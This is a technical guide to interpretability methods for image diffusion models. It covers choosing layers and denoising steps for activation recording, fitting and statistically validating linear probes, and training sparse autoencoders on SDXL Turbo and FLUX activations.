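Results from noised photographs may not carry over to generation. Noise hides content already in a photograph, whereas a generated image gets its content from the prompt and the starting noise. The smiling-face experiment shows that the two kinds of noisy image can contain different information. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) recorded activations during generation. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts that left something open, such as "a photo of a person", labelled the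 finished pictures with a classifier, and trained a probe on averaged activations at every layer and step. Gender was easier to read after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, with a peak near the bottleneck. Prompts like these are useful for animacy and threat too, because they contain no word for the property that a probe could detect instead.

Transformers have no bottleneck, but their middle blocks also work best for probing. *Diff-Feat* (Lan, Zheng and Yin, 2025) trained linear probes to identify which objects a photograph contains. Block 12 of the same 28-block DiT gave the best results at every noise level, and intermediate noise levels worked best overall.

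Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) challenge the coarse-to-fine explanation in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*. They trained the same transformer to predict the noise, the clean image, or a mixture of the two. They then measured how well they could use its activations to match parts of objects across pictures, such as one cat's ear with another's. In their account, early blocks store information about the noise and the image, middle blocks build up a description of what the image shows, and late blocks add the model's output prediction, which makes the description harder to read. Adding a trainable layer to the test improved the scores most in the late blocks, so much of the information was still there.

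They also found that the first of these phases lasts longer in models that predict a mixture, as Stable Diffusion 3.5 does. The best block in one model may therefore be too early in another. They did not test models as large as FLUX or Qwen-Image, so "about halfway" is only a starting point for those. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) includes two models that denoise the output of DINO, an image-recognition network, instead of pixels. Linear probes at their last block still identified the class more than 80% of the time. This fits Meng and colleagues' explanation, since these models have to output a description of the content.

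Activations also get larger with depth. *MMDiff* (2026) reports a steady increase across FLUX's 38 single-stream blocks. Anyone who joins activations from several blocks should rescale them first, or the last blocks will dominate.

### The conditional activation or the difference

With classifier-free guidance, each step produces a conditional and an unconditional activation. The detector in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* subtracts the unconditional activation from the conditional one, pools the result and joins the values from several early steps. At the first step, both passes start from the same noise, so the difference reflects only the prompt's effect.

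Later on, both passes receive a latent image that already contains the half-formed snake, so subtracting one activation from the other removes part of it. Tinaz and colleagues could still predict the layout from unconditional activations, although less accurately. The difference is therefore better for studying what the prompt contributes early on, and the conditional activation is better for studying what the picture contains. Models that run without a second pass produce only one activation.

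### A default recording plan

For a coarse property such as animacy or threat, in a U-Net that takes 50 steps, a reasonable plan is to record:

- the embedding as the denoiser receives it, and the random seed, from which the starting noise can be recreated;
- the bottleneck and its nearest neighbour on each side (in a transformer, blocks about a third, half and two-thirds of the way through);
- steps 1, 10, 25 and 50, with both guidance passes;
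- the mean and root mean square of each entry over all positions, plus the full grid for a few hundred pictures in case location turns out to matter.

This comes to 61,440 numbers per picture from the denoiser, or 1/1,200 of the full recording. The researcher should also choose one combination for the main result before looking at any scores. For studying the content of the picture, a good choice is the conditional activation from the expanding path at step 25, when the layout is mostly settled. The other combinations can then show how the result varies with layer and step.

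### Reporting only the best combination

Training a probe for every block of a 28-block transformer at each of 20 steps produces 560 probes. Suppose none of the activations contain information about threat, and the researcher tests each probe on 20 held-out categories, half of them threatening. If each probe in effect guesses once per category, it will get about 10 right. But if the 560 probes guess independently, there is a 96% chance that at least one will get 16 or more right. The researcher could then wrongly report that a certain block at a certain step detects threat with at least 80% accuracy.

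Real probes aren't independent, because neighbouring blocks and steps contain similar information. But even if they were equivalent to only 50 independent probes, the best one would get at least 15 of the 20 right more often than not.

Choosing layers by their accuracy on the training pictures is worse still, because a probe can fit those pictures more closely when a layer's activations have more entries. Zaleska and colleagues describe ranking layers this way, although they also plot accuracy on test pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, activations have 1,280 entries near the bottleneck and 320 in the outermost blocks, so training accuracy would tend to peak near the middle of the network even if every layer were equally informative.

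To avoid these errors, the researcher can divide the categories into three groups: one to train the probes, one to choose the block and step, and one to test the chosen probe once. If there are too few categories for that, the researcher can combine several layers into one input instead of choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues did this when they found that the best layer changed from step to step. Publishing the scores for every block and step also helps, because a real signal should appear across neighbouring blocks and steps, while a high score due to chance is more likely to be isolated.

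## Fitting a linear probe and judging its score

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to predict a label such as "animate". *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers, because a probe measures the network without changing it.

"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" uses a picture of a lion to explain why the probe should be linear. The image and the raw contents of its file both contain the lion, but a person can easily recognise it only in the image. Similarly, a network's layers can't add information about the input, but they can make it easier to use, which is what a linear probe measures. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of photographs, and a probe on the last block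 misclassified 31%.

An image generator's starting noise and embedding determine the finished picture if the sampler adds no further noise. A powerful enough probe could therefore predict anything about the picture from those inputs by repeating the generator's computation. A linear probe can't do that, so its score reflects how much of the computation the generator has already done at a given layer and step.

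### The procedure

Suppose the training set has 400 pictures labelled animate (*y* = 1) or inanimate (*y* = 0), each with an averaged activation of 1,280 numbers. The researcher begins by standardising each entry *x*, using its mean *m* and standard deviation *s* over the training pictures:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Without this step, the penalty introduced below would fall hardest on entries with a small range, which need large weights to have any effect.

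Reducing the number of entries can also help. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the training activations vary most and keeps, say, the first 50. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it may discard a direction that separates animals from objects if the activations vary little along it. Alain and Bengio also suggest keeping a fixed random subset of the entries.

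For a yes-or-no label, the probe is a logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *z* + *b*)))

Fitting the probe means finding the weights *w* and the offset *b* that minimise

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + *λ*‖*w*‖²

The sum runs over the training pictures and grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, and a larger *λ* makes the probe less sensitive to accidental patterns in the training pictures. For graded labels, such as average human ratings, ridge regression predicts *ŷ* = *w* · *z* + *b* and minimises Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + *λ*‖*w*‖². Both problems are convex, so fitting can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best, and two researchers with the same data and the same *λ* should get the same probe.

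Nested cross-validation is a way to choose *λ* without using the test pictures:

1. Divide the categories into five groups and set one aside for testing.
2. Fit probes with several values of *λ* on three of the remaining groups and score them on the fourth. Rotate until each of the four has been used for scoring.
3. Refit the probe on all four groups with the best *λ*, and score it on the group set aside.
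4. Repeat with each of the other groups set aside in turn.

Every picture then has a prediction from a probe trained without any pictures from its category. The researcher must compute the means, standard deviations and principal components from the training groups alone, and if comparing layers, must also choose the layer in step 2. For a final claim, it is best to hold out some further categories and test on them once.

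Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where the researcher puts the cut-off between "animate" and "inanimate". It is the probability that a randomly chosen animate picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inanimate one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For ridge regression, the usual measure is *R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)², where *ȳ* is the average label. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

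Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, used much the same procedure on two vision-language models. The test set had 355 pairs of construction scenes, with the same worker pasted close to an excavator in one picture and far from it in the other. Both pictures of a pair stayed in the same group, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the scene. On Qwen2.5-VL, the probe distinguished near from far with an AUROC of 0.824. Zhou picked the layer by its score on the same pictures, so the figure is probably a little high.

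### Why the training score is worthless

With enough dimensions, a linear probe can fit any set of labels perfectly. In two dimensions, a straight line can separate three points whichever of two labels each point has, as long as the points aren't in a line. More dimensions allow more points. With 400 pictures and 1,280 numbers for each, a probe classifies every picture correctly if it satisfies 400 equations, *w* · *z* + *b* = +1 for each animate picture and −1 for each inanimate one. There are 1,281 unknowns, the weights and the offset, so the equations have a solution whatever the labels are, unless some of the activations are exact combinations of others.

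A researcher could therefore label the pictures by tossing a coin and still find a probe with 100% training accuracy. Collecting more pictures reduces this risk slowly. Even with 2,562 pictures, a probe can perfectly separate half of all possible labellings. A penalty makes a perfect fit less likely, but the training score remains inflated by an unknown amount. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe's measurements are meaningless if the probe has enough inputs to fit random labels.

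### How precise the test score is

A probe's test score is an estimate, so it should be reported with a confidence interval. If a probe classifies a proportion *p* of *n* independent pictures correctly, the 95% interval is approximately *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 90% on 200 pictures, the interval is 90% ± 4.2 percentage points. The Wilson interval, which Zhou uses, is more reliable near 0% and 100% and gives 85.1% to 93.4% here.

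Pictures from the same category aren't independent, because a probe that gets one cobra wrong will probably get others wrong too. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of pictures per category. The value of *ρ* is 0 if errors are scattered at random and 1 if the probe gets each category entirely right or entirely wrong. Dividing the number of pictures by the design effect gives the number of independent pictures that would be equally informative. For a probe with 90% accuracy:

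| Test set | *ρ* | Equivalent independent pictures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 categories, 10 pictures each | 0 | 200 | ±4 points |
| 20 categories, 10 pictures each | 0.5 | 36 | ±10 points |
| 20 categories, 10 pictures each | 1 | 20 | ±13 points |
| 20 categories, 100 pictures each | 0.5 | 40 | ±9 points |
| 200 categories, 10 pictures each | 0.5 | 364 | ±3 points |

Testing on ten times as many categories shrinks the interval by two-thirds, whereas ten times as many pictures of the same 20 categories make almost no difference. Since nobody knows *ρ* in advance, a simple way to estimate the interval is to draw 20 categories at random from the 20 in the test set, allowing repeats, and recompute the accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the accuracies is a reasonable interval.

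### Shuffled labels

A score above chance may come from a mistake in the procedure, such as choosing the layer by its test score. To check for this, the researcher shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure many times, including the choice of layer and *λ*. The average score should be close to 50%. If it is 60%, information about the test labels is leaking into those choices. The spread of the scores also shows how high a score can get by luck.

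The researcher has to shuffle the labels by category, so that all cobras get the same label. If the researcher shuffles them picture by picture instead, 200 test pictures amount to 200 separate guesses, and chance scores will nearly always fall between 43% and 57%. But if the probe gets each of 20 categories entirely right or entirely wrong, chance scores can range from about 30% to 70%. A real score of 65% would therefore look far more impressive than it is when compared with the narrower range.

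Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal confounds, because it breaks their connection to fur as well as to animacy. A probe that only detects fur will still score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones.

### Control tasks

A probe might also succeed by memorising the label of each category. Hewitt and Liang devised a test for this in language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, and also assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "the" might always count as a verb. Grammar can't help with this control task, so a probe has to learn the answers word by word. They call the real score minus the control score selectivity.

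A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes by switching off random units during training, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

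Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on the real task (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make individual words easier to identify.

A control task for images randomly labels each category 0 or 1, such as 1 for cobras and spoons and 0 for terriers and mugs. If a probe learns these labels as well as it learns animacy, its animacy score may come from recognising individual categories such as cobras and terriers. This comparison is only informative when the same categories appear in training and testing. If whole categories are held out, the training data contains no information about their labels, so the control score has to be about 50%. Holding out categories already prevents this kind of memorising, so control tasks are more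 useful for judging studies that split their pictures at random.

Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but they disagree about how to interpret the results. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random labels can create a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. A linear probe on GPT-2 got 48.8% on their control task, but 35.8% when they replaced the model's weights with random ones. The control score therefore depends partly on how easily the activations identify each word, and low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe is too powerful. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many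 bits it takes to communicate the labels using the activations, which also accounts for how difficult it is for the probe to extract them.

### A network with random weights

A probe can read some properties because of the network's design and input, regardless of what the network has learned. To measure this, researchers probe a copy of the network with random weights. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers reduced the error from 8% to 2%. Li and colleagues' linear probe for parts of speech scored 38.8% on a random copy of GPT-2, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common part of speech. The score on the trained model was 89.6%, so training made parts of speech much easier to read.

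Comparing a trained network with a random one is fair only if both get equally well-fitted probes. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, probed DINOv3, a network that analyses images but doesn't generate them, for the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. With the same fixed penalty *λ* on the probe's weights, the trained network had an *R*² of 0.88 and the random one 0.33. With *λ* chosen by cross-validation, these rose to 0.91 and 0.66. The random network's activations varied much less, so its probe needed larger weights, and the fixed penalty had kept them too small.

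A denoiser with random weights can't turn noise into a picture. If it runs on its own, even from the same starting noise and embedding as the trained denoiser, it won't receive the partly finished pictures that the trained one works from at later steps. For a fair comparison, it should receive the latent images that the trained denoiser produced at the same steps.

### A probe without the network

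The researcher can also fit a probe directly to the network's input. When Kutluozen and colleagues did this with their cartoon scenes, a linear probe on pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels had an *R*² of 0.995, higher than the probe on DINOv3. The positions were already linearly readable from the pixels, so reading them from DINOv3 is not evidence that the network computed them. Each cartoon figure moved within its own lane, which made the task unusually easy for a pixel probe. A pixel probe is unlikely to do as well on animacy in varied photographs, but it will show whether brightness or background colour predicts animacy.

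An image generator's input also includes the prompt. If a probe on the text embedding scores 98%, a 98% score from a probe on the denoiser doesn't show that the denoiser adds any information about the property. Comparing the two probes is therefore most useful for prompts that don't specify the property, such as "a creature or a statue in a garden".

### Transfer to another style

A probe trained to detect animals only in photographs may rely on a cue that drawings and paintings lack, such as the texture of fur. Testing it on line drawings or watercolours without retraining can rule this out.

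Zhou's probe failed a transfer test on 140 unedited photographs, where its AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.521, close to chance. These photographs contained several workers, odd angles and partly hidden machines. Their labels came from people judging whether a worker was inside the excavator's reach, whereas the original labels came from distances in the picture. The probe may have learned something specific to the edited scenes, or the new labels may describe a different property. A transfer test is easier to interpret if only the style changes.

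Zhou also reports that separate probes for workers and excavators transferred without loss, detecting a worker in 96.4% of the photographs and an excavator in all of them. But every photograph contained both, and a probe that always predicted yes would have scored at least as well, so a transfer set also needs negative examples.

### Depth and salient objects in Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) applied linear probes to an early version of Stable Diffusion to test whether a model trained on flat images represents both the depth of a scene and which parts of the picture belong to the salient object, the one that stands out from the background. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each. After removing sexual, violent and corrupted images, and those without depth or a salient object, they had 246 for training and 371 for testing.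 They labeled the images with two existing programs, TRACER for outlining salient objects and MiDaS for estimating relative depth.

Each of the 16 self-attention layers has a separate probe at each step. A probe applies the same weights at every image position, then enlarges its grid of predictions to the size of the picture. On a layer with 16 × 16 positions, the training pictures provide about 63,000 positions for fitting 2,560 weights, so overfitting is less of a risk than the number of pictures suggests.

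The score for the outlines was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two shapes share divided by the sum of their areas. At the last step, probes on the expanding path of the U-Net averaged 0.85, while no probe on a randomised network scored above 0.30. The average error for depth was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the randomised network.

The gap is large, but 0.30 is easy to beat. Marking the entire picture as salient would score 0.46 if the object filled 30% of the frame. Chen and colleagues also don't specify whether the randomised network received the trained one's latent images. Their other comparison is more demanding. They fitted probes to a layer of the VAE, which processes the same latent image:

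| Step | Salient object, denoiser | Salient object, VAE | Depth error, denoiser | Depth error, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 15 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 15 of 15 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

At step 5, when the decoded picture still looks like noise to a person, a linear probe can read the salient object only from the denoiser. By the last step, the object is fairly easy to read from the VAE too. The step 5 result is the best evidence in the study that the denoiser computes the layout early.

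Chen and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. They moved an object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions and adjusted the activations until the frozen probe predicted the moved outline. They made these adjustments on the expanding path during the first five steps, kept the prompt and starting noise the same, and ran TRACER on the new picture. Across 1,855 attempts, the median Dice score between the intended outline and the new object was 0.69. The original object scored 0.46 against the same outlines. Similar edits to depth during the first three steps reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

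The objects therefore tended to move where the edits along the probe's direction were meant to put them, which is much stronger evidence than the probe scores alone. The comparison with unedited pictures doesn't show what an equally large change in another direction would have done, although a random change would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place.

### Readable along a line, but not laid out along it

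Kutluozen and colleagues argue that a linear probe can work even if the network hasn't organised its activations around the property. They compare two kinds of network on which a probe can score perfectly. In the first, a few properties account for most of the variation in the activations, so the activations form a nearly flat sheet with the properties as its axes. In the second, the activations form a large, curved surface, and the properties are just some of the many things that a weighted sum of the activations can recover.

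The argument depends on a result about random features, which are fixed random functions of the input. A weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any sufficiently smooth property. It is enough to have *kK*²*R*²/(*εδ*) features, where *k* is the number of properties, *K* limits the size of each feature, *ε* is the acceptable error and *δ* is the acceptable risk of failure. *R* (unrelated to the *R*² score) measures how complicated the properties are as functions of the input. Animacy is a very complicated function of pixels, so a random network with 1,280 outputs may have far too few. The result is a stronger warning about simple properties, such as position or colour, than about animacy.

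Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further measurements. Reverse predictivity swaps the roles and predicts the activations from the properties:

reverse *R*² = 1 − (variance left over after the prediction) / (total variance of the activations)

An activation might have 100 entries with equal variance, where two encode two properties and 98 encode unrelated information. A normal probe predicts both properties from the activation with an *R*² of 1, but the reverse *R*², which is the share of the activation's variance that the properties predict, is only 0.02. For a yes-or-no label, the reverse *R*² is the share of the activation's variance due to the difference between the two group averages.

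Two properties can't explain more variance than the two largest principal components, so Kutluozen and colleagues report the variance the properties explain as a fraction of the variance those components explain. A related measurement, spectral concentration, takes as many leading components as there are properties, weights them equally, and averages the fraction of each component's variance that the properties predict linearly. The last measurement, transfer, is how well a probe performs under conditions absent from its training.

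They tried these out on small networks that receive two hidden numbers in a scrambled form. Some had random weights, and the others had learned to report the two numbers, either with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The networks in this table are 1,024 units wide, and transfer means testing on larger values than in training:

| Network | Normal *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Spectral concentration | Transfer *R*² |
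|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.786 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The reverse score clearly separates these networks, but the normal score does not. The other two measurements work well on narrower networks but less well at this width.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested pretrained vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into activations. None of them was an image generator. The cartoon scenes came in two styles, one underwater and one in the Wild West, with the same layouts. Each cell gives the trained network first and its random copy second, and the last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions after a change of style:

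| Encoder | Normal *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

After training, the positions accounted for a much larger share of the variation in DINOv3's and CLIP's activations, but most of the variation was still unrelated to them. On photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, and their random copies reached 7% to 11%. The share can also fall as decoding improves. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, the normal *R*² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse *R*² fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

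A high reverse score doesn't prove that a network has learned anything. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of simple renderings of single objects, a copy of DINOv3 with random weights had a reverse *R*² of 0.67, while the trained model had 0.11. Shape, colour and position account for most of the pixels in these pictures, so a network that hardly changes its input scores well.

A low reverse score also does not rule out a single, consistent direction for animacy that the denoiser uses. An image generator has to represent colour, lighting, texture and layout as well, so animacy can only account for a small part of the variation. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based measurements undervalue properties in superposition. These measurements test whether a property dominates the activations, which is a stricter condition than having a direction of its own.

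*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a reason to expect such directions in language models. The parts of a transformer that move information between positions, and the part that produces the output, apply linear maps to the residual stream. For one of these maps to read a property correctly in every context, the property has to lie in the same directions every time. In one experiment, Saurez and colleagues gave a small transformer a nonlinear output stage and trained it on an arithmetic task. In some runs it got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%.

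The two arguments are compatible, because a property can have a fixed direction and still account for very little of the variation. But the theorem covers only properties that a linear map reads. A denoiser's layers also contain nonlinear stages, which could use animacy in a form that no linear probe would find.

For a coarse property in an image generator, transfer is probably the most useful of the three measurements, because it doesn't require the property to dominate. It is also easy to set up. A researcher can train a probe on "a photo of a snake" and "a photo of a rope", then test it on other animals and objects in prompts that begin "a watercolour of" or "a pencil drawing of". The researcher also needs to run the same test on a random copy of the network, because probes transferred almost as well on the random copy of CLIP as on the trained one, and better on the random ResNet-50 than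 on the trained one.

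## Training a sparse autoencoder on image-model activations

Training a linear probe requires labels for the property of interest, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features from unlabelled activations. The dictionary may contain a feature that researchers had not thought to look for, such as a direction for fangs, but it may also omit the property they care about.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

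The encoder takes an activation *h* and calculates a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

*s* = σ(*E*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

The matrix *E* has one row per feature, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and the function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

*h*′ = *s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*

Training adjusts the directions, the offsets and *E* to make the reconstruction error ‖*h* − *h*′‖² small. Dictionaries usually have more features than the activation has entries, so without a further rule the SAE could copy every activation perfectly using directions that mean nothing. The obvious rule is to penalise the number of non-zero strengths. But that number changes in whole steps, and training works by small adjustments, so researchers use substitutes:

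- **L1 penalty.** The loss includes *λ* times the sum of the strengths, which pushes weak ones to zero.
- **TopK.** The encoder keeps the *k* largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- **BatchTopK.** The encoder keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of activations, so that *k* is only an average. A position on a snake's head can use more features than a patch of clear sky.

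Suppose an activation has three entries, *h* = (4, 3.4, 3.7), and the dictionary has four features. For simplicity, the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Each feature's match is then its dot product with *h*:

| Feature | Direction | Match | Strength with TopK, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scales | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| gravel | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| fangs | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 | 0 |
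| fur | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.32 | 0 |

The decoder returns 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (4, 3, 4). The error is (0, 0.4, −0.3), whose squared length is 0.25, or 0.6% of the squared length of *h*. The reconstruction is excellent by that measure, even though it no longer includes the fangs.

With an L1 penalty and *λ* = 1, the best strengths would be 3.5 for scales, 4.5 for gravel and 0 for the others. The penalty removes the fangs too, but it also makes the strong features look weaker than they are. TopK avoids this weakening and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable *λ*.

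### One vector per image position

Researchers usually treat each position in an image generator's activation grid as a separate training example. Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo for one step on 1.5 million captions from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written captions for pictures from the web. Each block they recorded has 16 × 16 positions, so each SAE had 384 million vectors of 1,280 numbers to learn from. At two bytes per number, the vectors for each block take up about a terabyte.

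The same SAE processes every position, so each feature produces a 16 × 16 map of where it is active. In a picture of a snake, a feature for scales should be active only along the snake. Features can still encode location, even though all positions share the SAE. SDXL Turbo doesn't explicitly encode position in these grids, yet linear probes identified which position a block's input came from with at least 95% accuracy. Some features that Surkov and colleagues examined were active on the right side of the picture or the left side of faces.

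Neighbouring positions often contain nearly the same thing, so their activation vectors are partly redundant. In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, using either every position or a random sixteenth of them. On new pictures, sampling raised the average cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.962, while the squared error hardly changed.

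### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of four cross-attention blocks in the U-Net. They chose the blocks by switching off each of the 11 in turn and selecting the four that had the largest effect on images from five prompts. These were down.2.1 on the downsampling path, mid.0 in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 on the upsampling path. They trained each SAE on its block's output minus its input to isolate what that block adds to the residual stream.

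The autoencoder used TopK and had a dictionary of 5,120 features, four times the number of entries in the activation. After each training step, every feature's direction was rescaled to length 1, which makes the strengths of different features comparable.

To measure the quality of the reconstructions, they used explained variance, which is *R*² calculated over all the entries of the activations. They also regenerated 100 pictures with the reconstruction in place of the block's real output, and measured the change in each picture with LPIPS:

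| Block | Explained variance, 640 features, *k* = 10 | 5,120 features, *k* = 10 | 5,120 features, *k* = 20 | LPIPS, 5,120 features, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 62.8% | 73.7% | 78.8% | 0.258 |
| mid.0 | 51.5% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 0.163 |
| up.0.0 | 52.5% | 64.2% | 70.6% | 0.162 |
| up.0.1 | 58.7% | 67.1% | 74.2% | 0.145 |

Making the dictionary eight times larger added 7 to 12 percentage points, and raising the number of active features (*k*) from 10 to 20 added 5 to 8. Surkov and colleagues used *k* = 160 for their main measurements and *k* = 10 for many of their illustrations. These are separate SAEs, so feature 500 in one has no connection to feature 500 in the other.

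The choice of *k* is a trade-off. A larger *k* reproduces the activation more faithfully, but 160 features are harder to read than 10, and the individual features may be less meaningful.

### What the blocks specialise in

Surkov and colleagues suggest that down.2.1 sets the composition, up.0.0 adds local details, and up.0.1 fills in colour and texture. They could not clearly describe the role of mid.0, and switching it off has only a subtle effect.

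They tested part of this by adding five times a feature's activation at every position where it was active, then measuring how much the pixels changed. For up.0.1, pixels changed by an average of 68.6 inside the feature's active area and 21.9 outside it, out of a possible 765. For down.2.1, the averages were 101.4 inside and 78.7 outside. (The table's caption reverses the two columns, but the text makes the correct order clear.) So features in up.0.1 act locally, while those in down.2.1 change the whole picture, as expected of a block that handles composition.

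The evidence on colour is weaker. If a feature in up.0.1 represents a colour or texture, the areas where it is active should be fairly uniform in colour. The average difference from the area's mean colour was 74 for up.0.1, 85 to 86 for the other three blocks, and 91 for random pictures. The lower figure for up.0.1 fits this prediction, but features within each block varied by more than the gap between blocks. In the editing benchmark, edits to colour, material, background and style relied mostly on up.0.1, while edits to objects and poses relied mostly on up.0.0.

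The same subject can therefore have features with different roles in several blocks. For a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo, Surkov and colleagues found a feature for the sloth in down.2.1 and one for animal hair in up.0.1. Both would probably correlate with animacy. But a fur coat or a plush toy might activate the hair feature without the sloth feature, so anyone who claims to have found an "animal feature" has to say which block it is in.

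### From one step to many

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs only on pictures that SDXL Turbo generated in a single step, then applied them without retraining to four-step SDXL Turbo and to the original SDXL at 20 steps. On 100 pictures, explained variance stayed high throughout denoising, and the set of active features quickly became stable. Adding features also changed SDXL's pictures in the expected ways; for example, a tiger-texture feature put stripes on a pirate's face.

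A researcher can save a lot of work by training an SAE on the one-step SDXL Turbo and using it to study the slower SDXL. But SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL, so the two have more in common than most pairs of models. High explained variance at later steps could also come mainly from content that was already present at the first step, in which case an SAE could score well while missing everything the later steps add.

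### Flux and the problem of dead features

A dead feature never becomes active, so it takes up space in the dictionary without describing anything. During training, Surkov and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had been inactive for the last 10 million examples. To revive these features, they added a second term to the loss that trains them to reconstruct the activation, and they found no dead features at the end of training.

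The same remedy failed on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1 that can produce a picture in one step. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on its residual stream, mostly at the 18th double-stream block. More than 99% of the features died, with or without the extra term, leaving fewer than 1,000 in use. The reconstructions could still explain more than 60% of the variance.

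Most of the variance in Flux's activations lies along a few dozen directions. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring the second adds as much squared error as getting the first wrong by 1% of its standard deviation. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the SAE to learn features for the second direction, even if the model uses that direction to distinguish a rope from a snake.

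Shabalin and colleagues kept the share of dead features below 30% by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them along their principal components so that each component has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Standardising each entry of the original activations, as for a linear probe, is simpler and worked about as well. With either method, the researcher converts the autoencoder's reconstructions back to the original scale so that the image model can use them.

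Whitening gives directions that contain only noise the same weight as useful ones, so it should lower explained variance on the original scale. That seems acceptable when the goal is to find features. Shabalin and colleagues used activations only from the first step, when the input is pure noise, and didn't test whether the same dictionary suits later steps.

The same study also tested ITDA, a faster method that builds its dictionary from real activations. As it goes through the data, it adds each activation that the existing entries reconstruct badly. This takes minutes, and the resulting dictionary generally reconstructed activations better than an SAE of similar size. But its entries tended to represent general attributes such as colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. An SAE is therefore probably the better choice for finding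 objects such as animals and weapons.

### Telling the SAE which step it is reading

Activations at early denoising steps differ in scale and content from those at late steps. Training a separate SAE for each step, as Tinaz and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion 1.4, means that no single SAE has to handle these differences, but it doesn't show which feature at step 25 corresponds to a given feature at step 1.

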